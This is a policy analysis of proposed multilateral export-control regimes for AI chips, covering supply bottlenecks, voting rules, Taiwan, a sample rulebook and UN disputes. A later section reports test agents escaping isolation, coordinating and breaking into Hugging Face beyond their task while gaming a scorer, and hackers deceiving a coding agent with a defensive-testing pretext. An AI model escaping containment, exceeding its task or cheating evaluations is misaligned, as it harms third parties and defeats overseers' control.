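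Belfield would build this in four phases. Members would first give each chip a unique identity and record it in a register, which could begin with reports from just six companies. They would then trace each chip from holder to holder and run random audits, so that the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip. Next, they would require hardware security features. They would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the fourth phase. He expects this to work because chips go out of date so quickly that a stockpile offers little protection.

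In 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a regime meant to make a pause in AI training possible. It combines export controls with licences and limits on chip production. The regime would stop training runs above an agreed number of operations. An expert panel would revise this ceiling regularly, because improved training methods would soon allow more capable models to be trained under a fixed one.

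The most recent broad proposal is in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026), published by the Centre on Regulation in Europe. It describes a long-run club of the EU, the United States and possibly Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Members would build a common market, accept one another's industrial strengths and share the costs of security policy. The paper calls this unrealistic in the short term and proposes starting with a small, informal EU–US group that exchanges information on chip diversion and aligns enforcement.

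| **Proposal** | **Members** | **Scope** | **Licensing policy** | **What members gain** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wolf and Weinstein, 2022** | A core group of technology-producing democracies | Items, users and uses that the old regimes cannot address | Harmonised, and able to name countries | Easier trade with each other, relief from most American extraterritorial rules |
| **Belfield, 2024** | Chip suppliers at first, then any state that meets the safeguards | The most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | No large exports to states without approved safeguards | Continued access to chips |
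| **Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025** | Global | Chips, their production and large training runs | Licences and production limits tied to a training ceiling | A credible way to pause dangerous training |
| **Just Security, 2026** | Six suppliers | Chipmaking equipment first | Common restrictions on China | Equal terms for competing firms |
| **Calcara and Meyers, 2026** | The EU, the United States and possibly three Asian suppliers | Economic security, including export controls | Agreed protective measures in place of unilateral bargaining | A common market and shared costs |

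### Who holds the bottlenecks?

Outside China, a few places supply most of what it takes to make a frontier AI chip:

- Lithography: the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines. Japan's Nikon and Canon also make older types. The German firms Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optics and lasers.
- Chip design: the leading designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, are American, as are Synopsys and Cadence, which make chip design software.
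- Fabrication: Taiwan makes most advanced chips, nearly all of them at TSMC. South Korea and the United States have smaller shares.
- Memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Chip supply is more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. He counts five places whose participation is essential: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

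Each new member brings more of the supply chain under the rules, but if decisions require consensus, it also adds another possible veto. Suppose one member proposes a new control and each of the others has a 5 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the rest. With five members, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, so the proposal has about a 19 per cent chance of failing. The last column of the table shows how often it would fail if two objections were needed to block it.

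| **Group** | **What the new members add** | **One objection blocks** | **Two objections block** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, Netherlands, Japan** | Lithography, most chip design | 10% | Under 1% |
| **Plus Taiwan and South Korea** | Most advanced fabrication and memory | 19% | 1% |
| **Plus Germany** | Optics and lasers for lithography | 23% | 2% |
| **Plus the other 25 EU countries** | Fewer resale routes inside the single market | 79% | 45% |
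| **42 members, as in Wassenaar** | Mostly states without a bottleneck | 88% | 61% |

The first five members bring in all four bottlenecks. After that, the risk of deadlock rises much faster than coverage.

In practice, objections are not independent, and one reluctant supplier affects the outcome more than several agreeable ones. If one of the five had a 50 per cent chance of objecting because its largest exporter depends on China, the proposal would fail 57 per cent of the time.

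Requiring two objections to block a control would not entirely solve this. If the other members outvoted the Netherlands on lithography and the Dutch government ignored the result, the new control would not cover the only maker of the best machines. A country with a monopoly supplier has a veto in practice under any voting rule, unless the other members can offer it something or pressure it.

The EU could join as a single member, which would keep the group at five. But EU governments would still have to agree among themselves, so the risk of a veto would partly shift to the EU's internal decisions. If only the Netherlands and Germany joined, the group could decide faster, but goods could still leave the EU through a member state outside the group.

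### A seat for Taiwan

Taiwan belongs to none of the four regimes. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* lists it, with Singapore and Israel, among the important chip producers outside Wassenaar. Most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state, and existing members admit new ones by consensus. China could block Taiwan from joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Russia could block it from joining three of the four regimes. Neither country belongs to the Australia Group, but all of that group's member states are parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*. Taiwan has been unable to join that treaty.

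Taiwan is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its absence matters less while it voluntarily copies the Wassenaar control list. If a regime for AI chips also excluded Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, Taiwan would have no say over the thresholds and no right to see other members' denial notifications.

There are precedents for including Taiwan. During the Cold War, it was one of about a dozen non-member governments that tracked CoCom-controlled goods and helped enforce the restrictions. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan as a member in 2002, as a separate customs territory. A new regime could likewise define its participants as authorities that run their own export licensing systems, without taking a position on statehood.

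China would probably object to either arrangement, and some European governments might stay out to avoid a dispute with Beijing. The United States can avoid this problem through its trade agreement with Taiwan, which requires Taiwan to adopt the foreign direct product rule. But the agreement ties Taiwanese exporters to American policy, which Taiwan does not help to write, and it gives Japan and the Netherlands no assurance about Taiwan's licensing.

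### A sample set of rules

The illustrative design below combines ideas from the proposals with fixes for weaknesses in the older regimes. No government has proposed it.

| **Choice** | **Sample rule** | **Reason** |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Just Security's six, as "participants" | Covers the bottlenecks and makes room for Taiwan |
| **Decision rule** | A list change passes unless two participants object | Removes the single veto |
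| **Scope** | Advanced chips, the tools to make them and large rentals; entries lapse after two years unless renewed | Forces participants to update thresholds |
| **Licensing policy** | Refuse a large sale if the buyer will not identify its main users | Gives officials a common test |
| **No-undercut rule** | Consult for 30 days, then approve only if four of the six agree | The Australia Group lets a member decide alone after consulting |
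| **Information exchange** | Report refusals within a week, and large sales before shipment | Wassenaar's reports can arrive after the goods |
| **Sharing of losses** | A common fund pays half the lost profit on a signed contract | Weakens exporters' case for undercutting |
| **Adherents** | States that apply the list and accept audits get faster licences but no vote | Existing adherents receive little |
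| **Exit** | One year's notice, during which all duties continue | Stops a participant from leaving to make one sale |

The United States would also stop requiring its own licence for exports that another participant had approved under these rules, much as Wolf and Weinstein suggest. Otherwise BIS would decide most cases regardless of what the group agreed, because nearly all advanced chips fall under American law.

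### One data centre, two answers

Suppose a data-centre company outside the group orders servers containing 5,000 H100s from a Japanese supplier. One customer will rent 3,000 of the chips, but the company will not say who. Japan refuses an export licence on 1 March. By 8 March it has sent the other participants a notice with the buyer's name and owners, the site, the number of chips and the reason for the refusal.

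The company then orders the same servers from a South Korean supplier through a new dealer. The sample rules compare the site and the final users, so this still counts as the same sale. It would count as a different sale if the regime compared only dealers and models. When the application arrives in Seoul on 20 March, officials there find the Japanese notice and open a consultation, which ends on 19 April.

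The company now says its customer is a software firm in Singapore. South Korea considers the problem solved, but Japan replies that the firm's parent is headquartered in Shanghai. In that case the rental would come to about 47 million TPP, nearly four times the threshold at which the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence.

South Korea could refuse the licence, or offer to approve a sale that excludes the 3,000 chips. If it still wants to approve the whole order, the participants vote. Taiwan and the Netherlands support South Korea, while Germany and the United States support Japan. South Korea has three of the six votes, one short of the four it needs, so the refusal stands.

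At a hypothetical price of $30,000 per chip and a profit margin of 10 per cent, the South Korean supplier loses $15 million and receives $7.5 million from the fund. If the fund paid the full amount, the supplier would have no reason to lobby for the sale, but suppliers would also be rewarded for signing contracts with buyers they expect officials to reject.

Under Wassenaar's or the Australia Group's rules, South Korea could have approved the whole order despite Japan's objection.

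South Korea could also break the sample rules and issue the licence, since the commitment is political. Washington could then restore its own licence requirement for South Korean exports and refuse to license this one. If the United States approved a sale that South Korea had refused, no other participant could block it this way, because none has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. They could end licence-free trade with American firms or delay chipmaking tools for American factories, but this would also hurt their own exporters. The rules would therefore restrain the smaller participants more than the largest one.

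### Legitimacy, deadlock and trust

A small group can decide quickly, but the states it leaves out have little reason to respect its decisions. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, warns that excluded suppliers may build a parallel market with their own rules. Belfield concedes that critics could fault his agreement, as they have the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for unfairly dividing states into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it. He answers that current controls cut China off, while his agreement would offer it a way back in.

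Elcano suggests that outside states could endorse a statement of principles in return for benefits such as investment, technology transfers and training. These benefits would make cooperation more attractive but would not give those states a say in the rules. Many governments would be outside the regime. According to CSIS, fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, and nearly 150 are in a "grey zone" of weak oversight.

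A broader regime would have more legitimacy, but its members might never agree on anything. Elcano considers universal membership unworkable and expects that even a regime of all major suppliers would inherit their political disputes. The right size depends on the aim. Six suppliers could slow China's purchases of chipmaking tools without China's consent, but they could not enforce a worldwide limit on training, because Chinese companies already train frontier models on chips they have. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not claim that the political will for a global regime exists.

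The regime could start with suppliers and expand later, as Belfield proposes, but its original purpose may determine who will join later. China might accept safeguards that apply to every large developer, but it has little reason to join a group founded to hold back its industry.

Distrust of the United States is harder to fix with membership rules. Calcara and Meyers find that American export controls serve security, industrial advantage and deal-making, aims that often conflict. In April 2025, for example, Washington stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier controls. By July it had reversed the decision, reportedly in return for 15 per cent of the sales revenue. European governments fear that if they match an American control, Washington could drop it in its next deal with Beijing.

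A regime could require participants to give 90 days' notice before loosening their policy on a listed item. Allies would have time to object or adjust their own rules, although a US president could ignore the requirement if it were only a political commitment. The proposed STRIDE Act would legally require the United States to coordinate with allies, but it could not oblige the government to reach an agreement or keep to one.

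Americans have reasons for distrust too. In its case for a broader coalition, CSIS recounts that when China launched a national chip project in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it equipment while US officials were still discussing whether to license American sales. Calcara and Meyers acknowledge Washington's concern that some EU governments put less effort into enforcement than others. They think Europe would have more influence if its governments jointly used their position in lithography and other bottlenecks.

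Setting up even a loose regime takes sustained attention from political leaders. CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime* attributes Wassenaar's creation partly to close support from the president and the secretary of state. Negotiators still took 32 months to adopt the founding document. At that pace, talks that began in January 2027 would finish in September 2029.

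## Which AI risks would such a regime leave untouched?

The sample regime would limit what outsiders can buy or rent. It would not cover how the participants' own companies train, test and contain their models, and a serious accident can start inside those companies. One did in July 2026, when software agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

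### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. In the test, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had fewer safeguards than its public products, and most of the damage came from an internal research model that it never meant to release. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions through a server that supplied them with software packages.

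Three outside researchers carried out the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and some noted in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their task. The attacking agents had already worked out the hidden strings, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had done so, and they looked for clues about the program. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

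A team at OpenAI noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant, and testing resumed after repairs. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings.

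METR's researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not check OpenAI's account of how it responded. The story of the missed warnings therefore depends on OpenAI's own account, although a company has little reason to invent such a story about itself.

Export law had no obvious role, because OpenAI was running its own model on its own research systems. The order that made Anthropic switch off two models a month earlier concerned foreign users, and the US government's new reviews happen before a model's release. Neither would normally apply to a model that stays inside the company. Woodward and Rogoyski criticise regulators for focusing on the terms of release and neglecting how companies deploy and contain their models.

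They also reject the label "rogue" for the agents, because people had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. The August reports complicate this argument, because OpenAI found that its training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Better isolation would have contained the cheating but not corrected it.

### Which tool for which risk?

| **Risk** | **What export controls can do** | **What else it would take** |
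|---|---|---|
| **A rival's military builds a large AI cluster** | Slow it down and raise the cost | Suppliers who refuse the same sales |
| **A foreign group misuses a model over the internet** | Little, if the group hides who it is | Customer checks and monitoring by the developer |
| **A thief copies a model's weights** | Make the transfer illegal | Strong security at the developer |
| **A developer's agents escape from a test** | Almost nothing | Isolation, monitoring and a duty to report incidents |
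| **A member government uses AI to repress its citizens** | Nothing, if the system is homemade | Domestic law and courts |

The second risk has already occurred. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to target roughly 30 organisations, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The agent did an estimated 80–90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers had told the agent that it was carrying out defensive tests. They did not need to import a chip or obtain the model's weights.

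A regime could still influence what happens at home if members made access to chips conditional on safety rules. Belfield suggests that governments do this with their own companies. A developer would have to assess the risks before a large training run, protect the weights, accept audits of its data centres and share safety tests before release. The risk assessment might have helped with OpenAI's internal model because it would include plans for testing, whereas a check at release would have come too late.

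The United States would be the hardest member to hold to such a condition. It has the most frontier developers and could not be cut off from its own chips. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar weakness, because its requirement for full-scope safeguards does not apply to the recognised nuclear-weapon states.

### Did the controls buy time?

Chip controls may also create a new problem by giving China a stronger reason to build its own supply. Huawei's shipments, the best-known measure of that supply, overstate it. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI accelerators in 2025, but the American Enterprise Institute reports that most contained dies made in Taiwan that had entered China before American sanctions stopped the trade.

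That stockpile is running out, so most of Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million dies would have to come from Chinese factories. Some Huawei accelerators combine two dies. If all of them did, the target would be enough for 800,000 accelerators, no more than in 2025. Making most of the dies in China would still be a large step towards self-sufficiency. The institute's forecast that China can meet the target is based on the capacity of its machines rather than a count of chips produced.

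Quality is a bigger obstacle than quantity. SMIC may get as few as one working chip in five from its 5-nanometre process, and its factories depend on foreign equipment. ASML supplies 90 per cent of the world's immersion lithography machines.

Supporters of the controls can cite these figures to show that China makes only a small fraction of the AI chips that the American-led supply chain does, at a higher cost and on imported machines, while critics can cite the growing market share of Chinese toolmakers. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that a complete cutoff could speed up substitution, while limits on the number and performance of chips could keep a competitor in second place for longer.

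Both could be right, because controls can buy time and also speed up substitution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without controls China would import 100 units of computing power a year and make 5, with its own output growing by 20 per cent a year. Controls cut its imports to 30, but its own output now grows by 60 per cent a year. For the first seven years China adds less computing power each year than it would have without controls, and from the eighth year it adds more. If its output grows by only 40 per cent a year, it adds less for nine years. The useful question is therefore when China's annual supply would overtake what it would have been without controls.

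Three kinds of evidence would help to answer it:

- **Chinese-made dies.** A yearly count of working dies, without the Taiwanese stockpile, would show how fast domestic output is really growing.
- **Unrestricted products.** If Chinese toolmakers gained as much ground in equipment that foreigners could still sell freely, China's industrial policy would be a better explanation than the controls. SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022, so that work must have begun before the American controls of that October.
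- **Choices by buyers.** Chinese companies that are free to buy Nvidia's H200 but choose Huawei's chips would be a sign that substitution will last. If Beijing has to tell them to, the sign is weaker.

The gap between Chinese and American models is less informative. Kimi K3 did worse than the strongest closed models in simulated network attacks, which suggests that China is behind. But the test covered only cyber abilities, and Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent. Even an exact measurement would not show which of the two readings is right, because a Chinese developer can train a good model on smuggled or rented American chips.

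### The dispute at the United Nations

China has taken its complaint about export controls to the UN General Assembly four times since 2021, in versions of a resolution on the peaceful use of technology. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first version by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions, and a later version in November 2024 by 102 to 53, with 25 abstentions.

The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) notes with concern the "undue and increasing restrictions on exports", particularly to developing countries. It also objects to attempts to impose unilateral measures through "non-proliferation control arrangements", meaning groups like the four regimes. This paragraph of the text was more controversial than the rest and passed a separate vote by 87 to 53.

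The resolution's requests are milder. It urges states "not to maintain any restrictions incompatible with the obligations undertaken" and to keep talking, perhaps about common principles. It does not call for an end to the regimes, and it accepts that states should not abuse the right to peaceful technology to build weapons.

The votes only partly followed regime membership. South Africa, which belongs to Wassenaar, voted in favour, as did Brazil, which had just chaired two regimes. India voted against the paragraph on restrictions but abstained on the whole text. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also voted in favour. These four and Brazil are the five countries for which the United States introduced a special licence requirement for AI chips two years later.

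The Assembly adopted the resolution for the fourth time in late 2026, and China's foreign ministry now links it directly to AI. In *中国提交的决议再获高票通过* (2026), a Yicai news report of 4 December, a ministry spokesman says the technology gap between rich and poor countries is widening and accuses unnamed states of using export controls to build a technological "iron curtain". The report gives no vote count.

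The Nuclear Suppliers Group answers critics by saying that its members refuse few exports to parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the confidential figures support this, it is a good defence for controls on nuclear goods, but it would work less well for AI chips. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule capped Switzerland's chip purchases even though nobody suspected a Swiss buyer of wrongdoing. Also, states have not signed an AI treaty giving up a weapon in return for peaceful technology, so there is no treaty promise for refused buyers to invoke or treaty ban for suppliers to enforce.

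Fudan University applies the complaint to a BIS draft that leaked in March 2026. The draft would have required some form of American approval for large chip purchases almost everywhere. For projects with more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer to invest in American AI. According to the Fudan analysis, the United States is making itself the gatekeeper of the world's AI infrastructure and turning foreign data centres into American "enclaves".

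The draft rule's investment condition is difficult to defend on security grounds, because a data centre does not become safer when its owner invests in the American economy. Saif Khan, a security official under President Biden, also worried that Washington wanted the rule as leverage over allies. The government did withdraw the draft within days. The criticism from a Chinese university is also not neutral, and China restricts its own exports of rare earths.

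### Would fewer developers mean less danger?

Supporters of controls can accept much of this and still argue that slowing the spread of computing power limits how many actors could cause a catastrophe and gives governments time to write safety rules.

The arithmetic in the first half of the argument is sound. If ten developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 per cent. With five developers, it is about 10 per cent. However, making each of the ten half as likely to cause a disaster would reduce the danger by almost exactly the same amount, and only domestic rules can do that for the companies inside the group.

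It is also unclear how many developers export controls would remove. Woodward and Rogoyski put the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90 per cent. Most others already cannot afford to build such systems. In 2024 Belfield projected that the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of H100s or equivalent chips and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. No terrorist group could afford that, even without export controls. Controls make the most difference to actors that have the money, such as China and the Gulf states.

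The computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls as training methods improve. Belfield concedes that large gains of this kind would weaken the case for controlling chips. Under the American limit on rentals, a Chinese company can rent roughly 760 H100s in one data centre without a licence. Those chips would need about two years to perform as much computation as GPT-4's training used. If better methods halved the required computation every year, then in about three years the same chips could train a model as capable as GPT-4 in 90 days. In about five and a half years, they could do the same for a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

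The halving rate is an assumption, but any steady improvement has the same effect on a fixed limit. Such improvement does little harm if the controls are meant to keep China's best models behind America's, because the leaders benefit from better methods too. But if the controls are meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, such as help with designing a biological weapon, they can only delay access until a small cluster is enough.

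The value of a delay depends on what the supplier states do with it. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". After the damage, it voluntarily isolated the internal model's weights, delayed training runs and tightened its controls. It expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. The company had about six weeks between the first sighting of agents on the internet and the attack, and no rule required it to tell anyone or stop testing.
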